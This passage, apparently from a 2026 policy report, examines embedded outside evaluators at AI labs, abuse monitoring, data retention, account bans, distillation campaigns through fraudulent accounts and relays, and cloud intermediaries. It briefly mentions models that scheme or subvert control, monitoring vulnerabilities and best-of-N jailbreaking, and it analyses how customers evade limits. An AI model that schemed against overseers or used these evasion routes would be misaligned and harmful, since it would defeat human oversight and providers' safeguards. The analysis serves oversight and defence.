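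As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions accurately, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were embedded at the company, with roughly the same access as its own risk staff (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic can't veto their reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can tell the public if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

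OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot from early December.

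| Evaluator | What it examines | A main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data or privileged legal exchanges, and usually no model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
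| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi,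 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the projects but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

Anthropic's terms are closer to its pledge, but six people can't read everything a large AI company produces. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside big banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. Another difference is that Anthropic invited METR, whereas a regulator sends examiners to a bank.

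### Secrecy and the choice of examiner

Companies have good reasons to restrict outside testers. Some tests use models with lowered safeguards, and in August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests at two outside partners. An evaluator may also work for a competitor before or after the evaluation. Evaluators can reduce these risks by taking precautions. METR, for example, rehearses awkward questions with new staff, assigns documents one of six confidentiality levels, and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see an unreleased model's outputs. But a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. For instance, a commercially valuable training method might be the reason a model learned to deceive.

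Companies still choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR's record is some evidence against this worry. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR access five months later. In October, METR published an account of new vulnerabilities that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the next month. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free access and tokens.

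Less established evaluators have less bargaining power. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from firms new to it, so it has the most control over evaluators when the public has little evidence for judging their independence.

Employees must also feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, an assessor who relies on staff to point out what is missing would learn less from them, whichever account of the dismissals is right.

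Security can justify background checks, company-owned devices and the redaction of real secrets. It is a weaker reason for a company to choose which employees an evaluator may talk to, or to withhold every result about an internal-only model from the public, since the company could use such a model for months without releasing it. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over OpenAI will see them. It will also report publicly what access it asked for and which requests OpenAI refused.

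## Monitoring use and suspending accounts

Most of a provider's controls either apply before a customer gets access or count requests without reading them. A provider needs abuse monitoring to learn what customers do with a model. Automated systems, and sometimes staff, look for breaches of the provider's rules. Monitoring works best when the provider keeps what customers wrote, but many customers have good reasons to object to that.

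### From a flagged prompt to a closed account

Automated checks start while the model is still answering. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run several classifiers alongside a conversation, each a version of Claude that looks for one kind of violation. It also compares the hashes (short digital fingerprints) of uploaded images with those of known child abuse images. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes similar tools, along with reports from users.

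User reports seem less dependable. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers from CCDH, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content in ChatGPT. They almost never got a reply, though this was one small test. Reports are probably even less help with an API, where often only the customer sees the output.

A classifier's flag is weak evidence on its own, because honest users far outnumber those who misuse the model. Suppose that 100 of a provider's million accounts are misusing it, and that a classifier flags 90 of them along with 1% of the honest accounts. It then flags about 10,090 accounts, fewer than one in a hundred of which are misusing the model. Banks have the same problem with their alerts. Closing every flagged account would mostly shut out honest users, so the provider has to look at each account's history, have a person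 review the case, or both.

OpenAI monitored use and suspended accounts in 2024, according to its EU report on ChatGPT and related services for that year. Software tracked each account's violations, warned the user that the account was at risk, and could cut off one service or the whole account after repeated misuse. Staff had typically reviewed the individual violations that could lead to a cutoff. An egregious violation, such as uploading child abuse images, could end an account without prior warning. The report doesn't give the number of lesser violations that would end an account.

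Google staff may first ask a cloud customer to explain the flagged prompts. If the customer doesn't address the problem, or if the abuse is severe or repeated, Google may suspend or terminate the customer's access to its AI platform or to all of Google Cloud. A company that also runs its website and databases there could lose access to those too if it ignores the request or if Google makes a mistake.

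A provider can also throttle an account, which slows it down without closing it. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* lists throttling, suspension and permanent termination among Anthropic's penalties. Throttling makes sense when a provider suspects an account but isn't sure, because the customer's product still works, though not as well, if the suspicion is wrong. Suspending an organization's account cuts off everyone who depends on it, including users who did nothing wrong.

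Customers can appeal, and at OpenAI a person reviews the appeal. OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by submitting manifestly unfounded notices. Appeals don't always correct mistakes. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, a user complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. A reply, apparently from OpenAI's support staff, said a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and asked affected users to open a support ticket.

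### Signals in text and signals in traffic

Classifiers mostly examine the content of prompts and the model's answers. Providers also have metadata, such as the number and timing of requests, the payment method and the network the requests come from. OpenAI treats usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from customer content, so it still has these records for a customer who keeps its text out of the abuse logs.

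Metadata is most useful for detecting stolen credentials. If an accounting firm normally sends 200 requests each working day and one night sends 50,000 from another continent, the provider can suspect theft without reading the requests. Shared payment cards or servers can also link accounts that look unrelated. But someone who asks one dangerous question a day produces no unusual traffic.

A classifier can detect a harmful purpose from the content of a single request, but only if it can interpret that content. OpenAI's moderation model had limited support for languages other than English until September 2024, when the company announced a new version. OpenAI said the new version performed better in Spanish, German, Chinese and several other languages than the old one had in English. A provider that relied on the old version would have unintentionally monitored some customers much less closely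 than others.

### How long providers keep prompts

The standard periods range from 30 to 90 days, but they cover different things.

| Service | What the provider keeps for monitoring | Standard period | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, as of November 2026 | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Approved customers' content |
| Google's Gemini API, paid use, since December 13, 2024 | Prompts, context and responses | 55 days | None stated |
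| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models, as of November 2026 | Prompts that need investigation | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models, as of November 2026 | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Projects with the model provider's approval |
| Anthropic's Covered Models, since June 9, 2026 | All prompts and responses | 30 days | Customers whom Anthropic exempts |

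The Gemini period comes from Google's *Abuse monitoring*, and Willison recorded the date it began. Google's 90-day period covers only suspicious prompts, so it isn't necessarily stricter than the 30-day period, in which Google keeps everything for the models it considers riskier. Keeping everything lets an investigator go back to a prompt that seemed harmless when the customer sent it.

Anthropic's Covered Models are those whose capabilities it considers a substantial step up and a higher risk if misused. *Covered Models* listed Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The data retention rule for these models mainly affects organizations that previously had zero data retention, meaning the provider discarded prompts and responses after processing each request. The rule also applies when the models run on other companies' clouds. If a classifier flags a commercial customer's chat as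 a violation, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

OpenAI offers approved customers two ways to keep their content out of its abuse logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring does only that, while Zero Data Retention also turns off a feature that stores responses for later use. Under both, OpenAI still keeps images that may show child abuse for manual review, and text in batch jobs can stay on its servers until the customer deletes it. Customers who want their data stored outside the United States must first be approved for one of these options, so requests for local storage can also reduce the content available for monitoring.

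OpenAI can withdraw both options for particular customers and models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It can then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI says it gives the customer written notice in advance, which is sensible when the suspect is one of the customer's own users, because that user won't necessarily hear about it. But if the customer itself is the suspect, the notice gives it time to stop or move elsewhere.

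### One request or a whole history

A provider that doesn't store the text of requests and responses can still run classifiers on each request as it arrives and record any alerts. But it can't check later whether an alert was correct or apply a better classifier to past traffic. If a hospital reports an attack, the provider may be able to show that an account sent 4,000 requests that night, but not what the attacker asked for or received.

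It also can't connect related requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. A harder case is a harmful project split into questions that are each harmless. An intruder might ask the same questions as a system administrator, such as how to find outdated software on a network, how to fix a script that logs in to many machines, and how to move large files without slowing the connection.

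A rough calculation shows how much the history can add. Suppose that one customer in 100,000 is planning an attack, and that attackers are three times as likely as honest customers to ask a certain kind of question. After one such question, the chance that the customer is an attacker is about 3 in 100,000, far too low to act on. If the customer asks ten of them and each counts as independent evidence, the odds become

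3¹⁰ / 100,000 ≈ 0.59,

which is a probability of about 37%. That would justify having a person look at the account, though not closing it. In practice the questions aren't independent, because an honest security tester asks all ten as part of the job. The customer's stated purpose can help to tell the two apart.

A stored history of prompts can expose an attacker, but it also reveals information about other users. One prompt from a law firm might contain a paragraph of a contract, while a month of prompts could contain the whole case, including the client's weak points. Stored text can also reach people other than the provider. Governments made 75 requests to OpenAI for users' content in the second half of 2025, and it disclosed data in 62 cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 such requests in the next six months. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects privacy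 in a way that monitoring training runs does not, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology.

### Monitoring without reading

The simplest way to protect customers' privacy is to delete their text soon. Keeping it for thirty days is enough to catch somebody who works quickly, but a customer can obviously avoid detection by spreading questions out. In the example above, a customer who asked one question every two weeks would never have more than three in the window, and the odds would never rise above 27 in 100,000. A provider could keep only the classifier's scores for longer, which reveal much less than the text. But the scores don't help if no classifier in use at the time was built to detect that kind of project.

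Access controls limit who can read conversations while Anthropic retains them. Anthropic says none of its staff can read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged them. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. These controls protect conversations from curious employees, but a court could still order Anthropic to hand them over.

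Google's approach for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) is closer to aggregate analysis. It turns the logs into "anonymized shingles" and analyses patterns of use. In text analysis, shingles are short overlapping runs of words or characters, and two texts that share many of them are probably near-copies. This method should work well against hundreds of variations of one prompt, but poorly against a project split into unrelated questions, which have few phrases in common.

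OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed to let software read the history without letting their own staff read it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which keeps the text on the customer's infrastructure or, in a version then under development, on OpenAI's in encrypted form, with the customer holding the keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can share the text to appeal. OpenAI could therefore suspend a customer over text that none of its staff had read, and would need the customer to share that text to find out whether the alert was wrong.

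Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system in September 2026, after work with more than 100 companies. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. The flags go to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This works well for a bank with a rogue employee or a leaked key, because the bank wants to find the culprit and its staff already have clearance to read the material. It is much weaker when the customer is the attacker. Keeping logs in separate stores under separate keys presumably also makes it harder to compare text from unrelated customers, and both companies say serious misuse can involve several accounts.

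Anthropic planned to phase in the system during the autumn. In the meantime, it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic argued in the same announcement that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not sufficient, so for these customers it temporarily accepted the gap that its 30-day rule was meant to close.

### What the companies publish about results

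Anthropic (2026) reports the number of accounts it bans and the appeals it receives in each half-year. The table adds earlier figures from Anthropic (2025) for late 2024 and from two later Anthropic editions, one for early 2025 and the other for appeals in late 2025. A blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, quotes the company's ban count for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
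|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and appeals succeeded about three times as often as before. Anthropic doesn't explain either change. Appeals may have succeeded more often because more bans were mistaken or because reviewers became more lenient. The counts combine different offences, including use from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, and they don't separate API organizations from people who use the chatbot.

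Appeals give only a rough idea of how many bans were wrong. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, the total number of wrongful bans would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably well below that, because someone running a thousand throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal, although some honest users don't appeal either.

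OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no count of banned accounts, but the company describes selected cases in threat reports. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia and combined manual prompting with an automated chatbot. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. These cases show that monitoring can uncover organized misuse, and they help other companies recognize the same methods. The reports cover only what OpenAI found, so they can't show how much it misses.

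Readers could judge much better how well monitoring works if they had two figures: the share of honest accounts that a provider flags or bans (the false-positive rate) and the share of abusive accounts that it misses. OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither for API customers. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 discusses possible errors but gives no error rate for account bans. Both companies also file standard data tables under the EU's Digital Services Act. The 2025 tables cover consumer services such as ChatGPT and parts of Claude.ai, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* and Anthropic's overview.

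A provider could estimate how much abuse it misses by having staff read a random sample of accounts that no classifier had flagged. This requires stored text, so it would leave out customers with zero data retention, and staff would be reading the conversations of people nobody suspects. The provider could instead plant test accounts that imitate known kinds of abuse and count how many its systems catch. This is less intrusive, but it tests only for methods the provider already knows about.

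## Evading limits with many accounts and resold access

Rate limits, spend caps and suspensions apply to accounts, but one person or company can hold thousands of them. A similar tactic in banking is called structuring, where a customer splits a large sum into deposits too small to report. How much a per-account limit restricts a determined customer therefore depends mostly on the price of another account.

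### The price of another account

Suppose somebody wants Q answers from a model and can get q answers from each account before it reaches a cap or the provider closes it. They need Q/q accounts. If each account costs p to obtain, the accounts cost

p × Q/q

in total, or p/q per answer, on top of the price of the usage itself.

A million 1,000-token answers from Claude Opus 5.5 would use up a Start customer's budget for 40 months, so someone who wanted them all in one month would need 40 Start accounts if Anthropic closed none of them. If Anthropic closed each account after 1,000 answers, they would need 1,000 accounts.

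A provider can raise the total cost of evading its limits by making accounts more expensive, giving new accounts less to use, or closing related accounts together. The table shows the effect of each for a million answers, using made-up prices.

| Defence | Price of an account | Answers per account | Accounts needed | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
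| An identity check that adds $30 | $40 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $40,000 |
| Starting limits cut by three-quarters | $10 | 250 | 4,000 | $40,000 |
| Closing ten related accounts whenever one is detected | $10 | 100 | 10,000 | $100,000 |

Smaller starting limits only help against people who use their accounts to the limit. They don't affect someone who keeps usage low on each account, but they might lose an honest start-up customers if its product suddenly becomes popular. Making accounts more expensive or slower to open works even against people who use each account lightly, but honest newcomers face the same expense or delay.

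The last row follows from how long accounts last. If the provider has a 1% chance each day of detecting an account, the account lasts 100 days on average. If the provider can tell that ten accounts belong together and closes them all when it detects one, the group lasts about ten days, because there are ten chances of detection each day. Ten accounts running for ten days produce no more than one account running for a hundred. Linking accounts reliably can therefore remove most of the benefit of running them side by side, though the operator can still open new ones.

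### The 2026 distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it counted over 16 million exchanges, attributing 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

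Rate limits can hardly have restricted either campaign. The February accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would take about 13 minutes at Anthropic's old entry limit of 50 requests a minute. Each Alibaba account averaged about 26 exchanges a day over 45 days, which is unremarkable for a software developer. Nine accounts sending 50 requests a minute around the clock could have sent as many requests in that time as all 25,000 Alibaba accounts did, if spend caps had allowed it. The operators probably used so many accounts more to look ordinary and survive bans than to get around rate limits.

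The average number of exchanges per account also differed greatly between campaigns. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of fraudulent accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

The alleged Alibaba campaign began two months after Anthropic announced better detection and stricter verification for educational, research and start-up accounts. Exchanges per account were still about 70% higher than in the February figures. If accounts cost the same in both periods, the account cost per exchange fell by about 40%. This is weak evidence that the new defences failed, because account prices may have risen and Anthropic may have counted the two campaigns differently.

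These are one company's allegations about its competitors. Anthropic says it identified the three February companies "with high confidence" from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, the observations of other firms. It also says that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These claims are fairly specific, but the announcement includes neither the records outsiders would need to check them nor a response from any of the accused companies. Anthropic also wants government action. Its June letter asked Congress to penalise Chinese labs and tighten access to advanced chips. Alibaba had no comment, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy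 called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

On September 8, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI sided with Anthropic in a joint advisory that named the same four companies, plus StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The advisory calls these campaigns the "core" of the companies' AI development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

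The volume alone doesn't establish that, because one legitimate customer on Anthropic's Scale tier can buy billions of tokens in a month. But a few billion well-chosen tokens might improve a model considerably late in its training. Measuring that effect would require comparing models trained with and without those tokens.

### Relays

Many of the accounts in such campaigns may belong to relays rather than to an AI lab. A relay is an unauthorised service that pools accounts and resells access through them. Lawful resellers also put many users behind one account, but with the provider's permission.

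Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, argues that Anthropic and the White House both misread this market when they described pools of accounts as designed by a few labs. Relays advertise openly, and their customers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists. Anthropic's own description partly supports Qian, because it includes one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the 24,000 accounts may therefore have served many people besides the labs' staff.

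Team Cymru, a company that tracks malicious internet activity, published the best measurement of relays on September 22, 2026. It confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the count later passed 80,000, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*. All but 58 of the first 10,867 ran one of two freely available programs, so the method finds typical relays well but could easily miss a lab that had written its own software.

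The researchers counted servers rather than accounts or customers, and some of the servers could be idle or shared by a few friends. The rise from 10,867 to 80,000 may also reflect more scanning instead of a growing market. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11% of them, so a provider couldn't block most relays by refusing traffic from a few hosting companies.

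Team Cymru's researchers also looked at the traffic of 304 relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong sent these relays about 14 terabytes and received more than 7 terabytes. Seventeen of the relays connected directly to Anthropic's API, sending it 81 gigabytes and receiving 1.4 gigabytes.

The researchers couldn't read the prompts or answers, so they couldn't tell whether anyone was distilling Claude. They considered the high volume consistent with automated, large-scale querying, but it is also consistent with ordinary programming, because a coding agent typically resends its instructions, files and earlier steps with each request and may get only a few lines back. At about four bytes per token, 1.4 gigabytes of plain text would be 350 million tokens, costing $7,000 at Opus 5.5's output price. Seventeen relays serving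 ordinary developers could plausibly use that much in eight days.

### Why resold access is so cheap

Qian found that relays typically charge 70% to 90% less than the providers' official prices. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) reports median discounts of 94% to 98% at the ten cheapest relays it tracks. No relay could stay in business at such prices if it paid the provider's list price and delivered what it advertised.

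Free credit explains part of the difference. In August 2026, Okta, which sells login and sign-up software, described a relay with nearly 900 active users that pooled cloud accounts, each with $100 of promotional credit. The relay charged customers 5% to 15% of the official price. At those rates, each account's credit sells for $5 to $15, so the relay profits only if it obtains accounts for less than that.

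A check that added $20 to the price of an account would put this relay out of business. The same check would add $500,000 to the cost of a campaign with 25,000 accounts. At the volume alleged against Alibaba, that is less than two cents per exchange, which the company could easily afford. Higher account prices would also drive away people looking for a discount before people who can't get official access at any price. Abuse could fall overall, with a larger share of the remainder coming from organizations that badly want the provider's model.

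It is unclear how much identity checks add to the price of an account. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass checks in person, and cites an earlier black market in which iris scans for Worldcoin, a digital identity project, sold for under $30. If verification adds about that much to the price of a Claude account, it would put many relays out of business but would not stop a wealthy lab. It would also increase demand for the identities of poor people, who could later be blamed for what others did with accounts opened in their names.

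A stolen account avoids the check if its real owner, who also pays the bill, has already passed it. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes one victim who was charged $25,000 and an organization that was billed nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. Okta also examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of login tokens for technology and AI services that still worked, as well as dozens of API keys. In the formula, a stolen account can have a low p and, until the owner notices, a high q because it comes with the owner's limits.

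Some relay operators also make money by selling their customers' prompts and the model's answers, so a lab could buy training data without sending a request to Claude. Others secretly substitute a cheaper model, which cheats the customer but takes less from the provider.

Closing a relay's accounts doesn't remove the businesses that supply it. Qian explains that separate firms usually provide the accounts, phone numbers and payment services, so another relay can soon take over the customers. This fits a House committee's finding, reported by ASIS International, that Chinese users kept their access through resellers and other intermediaries even after US labs tightened their controls.

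### Linking accounts

Providers can look for signs that supposedly separate accounts are coordinated. The accounts may share a payment card, device or internet address, start and stop at the same times, or each handle part of a steady stream of work. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, which suggested that someone was balancing the load between them.

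Similar prompts are probably the hardest sign for a distiller to hide, because they reflect what the distiller wants from the model. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Relays weaken this signal by mixing those requests with other customers' work. A provider also can't compare text that it has agreed not to keep or scan.

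Linking accounts can make evasion more expensive even when the operator avoids detection. To keep a thousand accounts from being linked, the operator has to pay for separate cards, connections and devices, which raises p, or leave accounts idle at irregular times, which lowers q.

The number of possible comparisons makes mistakes likely. A provider with a million accounts has

1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion

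pairs of accounts. Even if its test wrongly links only one unrelated pair in a billion, it produces 500 false links. Each of these can do more damage than it seems, because a false link between an honest account and one member of a relay may connect it to the whole relay. A single shared signal is therefore a poor reason to close an account.

If accounts were harder to create in bulk, the provider would have fewer to link. Okta recorded over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up to an AI video service from 251 addresses, an average of more than 400 each. (Kirk says the attempts took place over a month, while Okta's earlier account gives dates three years apart.) Okta recommends requiring passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a user's device, and says it hasn't seen one used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. However, Okta sells passkey support, and fraudsters have little reason to use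 passkeys while most services accept an e-mail address.

### Shared offices and universities

Honest users can look like a relay. Suppose 300 students on a university course have to analyse the same data with Claude by Friday. They use the same network, send nearly identical prompts and are busiest on Thursday night. If the university pays for their accounts, they also share a payment method. All these signals suggest a single operator, and requiring several of them before acting doesn't prevent the mistake because they have the same innocent cause. Unrelated start-ups in a shared office can cause similar problems when they use one internet connection and buy the same software.

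If a provider closed every account on a campus network because one of 2,000 users was selling access, it would wrongly ban 1,999 people. It could instead look for differences between how a class and a relay use the service. Students usually ask about other subjects too, and they use the service less after an assignment is due, whereas a distiller may keep requesting the same kind of answer for weeks.

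When the evidence is unclear, asking the owners of linked accounts to verify their identities seems better than closing the accounts. Verification would take each of the 300 students a few minutes, but a relay operator would have to find 300 different people. Students who failed the check for innocent reasons would need a way to appeal to a person.

Operators can also route traffic through ordinary home connections. Okta warns that blocking those addresses is risky because they often have no history of malicious use. The households might not know that their connections carried the traffic.

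### Sharing indicators between companies

One provider sees only part of a pool that uses several companies' models. If an operator pays for accounts at three companies with the same card, any of the three could discover the fraud and warn the others, so the accounts would face three chances of detection each day instead of one. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities, and Eastland reports that it exchanges information about distillation with OpenAI and Google. Team Cymru gave the affected providers the addresses of the relays it had found.

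Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic believes antitrust rules make such exchanges harder than they should be and has asked Congress to help. The rules exist because competitors could use a shared blacklist to shut out a customer or a rival. The companies could reduce that risk by sharing only technical evidence, such as a card's fingerprint or a relay's address, and deciding separately whether to close an account.

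Shared lists can also spread one company's mistake to the others. If a university's address ended up on such a list, its students could lose access to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in the same week, and an appeal to one company might not correct the records of the other two. Addresses change hands, so an entry should expire unless somebody has confirmed it recently.

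## Customers reached through clouds, routers and other firms' products

Many companies, unlike relays, lawfully pass other people's requests to a provider. Suppose a patient uses an app that explains hospital letters. The app maker might get its model from a router, a service that offers many companies' models through one account. The router might buy from a cloud platform that runs another company's model. The table shows what each company would typically know and control.

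| Company | Its customer | What it knows about the patient | Whom it can limit or cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| App maker | The patient | Login details and prompts | The patient |
| Router | The app maker | Prompts, perhaps with a pseudonym | The app maker and all its users |
| Cloud platform | The router | Prompts, perhaps with a pseudonym | The router and all its customers |
| Developer | The cloud platform | Anything from full prompts to nothing | Everyone who uses the model on that cloud |

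Each company in the chain mostly knows only its direct customer, much as a bank that processes payments for another bank knows that bank better than its customers. A decision higher up the chain also affects more people, most of whom had nothing to do with the problem. The app maker can block one patient, but a cloud platform that suspends the router cuts off every app the router serves.

Ansari treats the developer, the company that serves the model and the end user as separate roles, because any of them could cheat. A company serving someone else's model could, for example, lie about which model it is running.

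### Buying Claude directly or through a cloud

Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares two ways for AWS customers to get Claude. With the Claude Platform service, Anthropic runs the models and processes the prompts, while AWS handles logins and billing. With Amazon Bedrock, AWS does all of this and also sets the rate limits. Google Cloud likewise offers one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. In Microsoft's Foundry, Microsoft handles identity and billing while Anthropic runs Claude.

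These arrangements affect whether Anthropic knows its customers. A company that signs up for Claude Platform on AWS gives Anthropic its name, country and intended use, and accepts Anthropic's commercial terms. A Bedrock customer doesn't need an Anthropic organization, so to enforce its ban on Chinese-controlled companies, Anthropic would presumably depend on AWS to check who owns the customer. Anthropic's terms apply to customers of the Google-managed version, but Google investigates suspected breaches and can suspend those customers.

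Limits don't carry over either. Each company that joins Claude Platform on AWS gets a new Anthropic organization in the Start tier, even if it already has a large allowance with Anthropic directly, and it can keep using the old organization. A firm with a Start account in both places could spend $1,000 a month and generate 800,000 output tokens a minute from Claude Opus 5.5, twice what either account allows. Anthropic could combine the usage of the two accounts, since it runs both services, but any further use through Bedrock would count only against AWS's quotas.

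Google pools newer versions of the same model line under one quota, according to Google Cloud's *Quotas for Anthropic Claude models*. Google's customers therefore can't combine separate allowances for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, although Anthropic's direct customers can.

The rules for moving up a tier on Claude Platform on AWS seem to have changed during 2026. In May, AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* said customers would not move up automatically. By November, Anthropic said they could move up automatically as they built a history of paid AWS invoices. AWS invoices customers monthly for past usage, so a new customer can't buy a higher tier in minutes, as they can at OpenAI. These customers see a "Custom" label in place of their tier, and the label also appears on Anthropic's own Google Cloud service.

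Spend caps are looser on Claude Platform on AWS than they look, because the spending record can lag by about two hours. A Start customer who generates 400,000 tokens of Opus 5.5 output a minute spends $8 a minute. After reaching the $500 cap, that customer could spend up to another

$8 × 120 = $960

before requests began to fail, and would have to pay for it.

### Who looks for abuse on a cloud

Claude Fable 5 shows how much monitoring can vary for a single model. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when the model came to Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. Until then, AWS had not shared the text of Claude customers' requests with Anthropic, and many companies had chosen Bedrock for that reason.

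Customers objected strongly. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock was valuable because it stood between companies and model developers, and that without this separation it was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features. A German user called the change a deal breaker. Another user, who handled health data, asked whether Anthropic would sign the agreement that US law requires before a company can share patients' records, since the existing agreement was with AWS. The requirement also took effect when the models launched, so security teams had no time to prepare.

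AWS has since taken over the monitoring. Under its *Data retention* rules from November 2026, AWS keeps Fable prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and does the human review that Anthropic requires, without sharing the text with Anthropic. Google, however, says Google Cloud customers must still share Fable 5 data with Anthropic.

| How a customer gets Fable 5 | Who runs the model | Who sets rate limits | Who monitors the text |
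|---|---|---|---|
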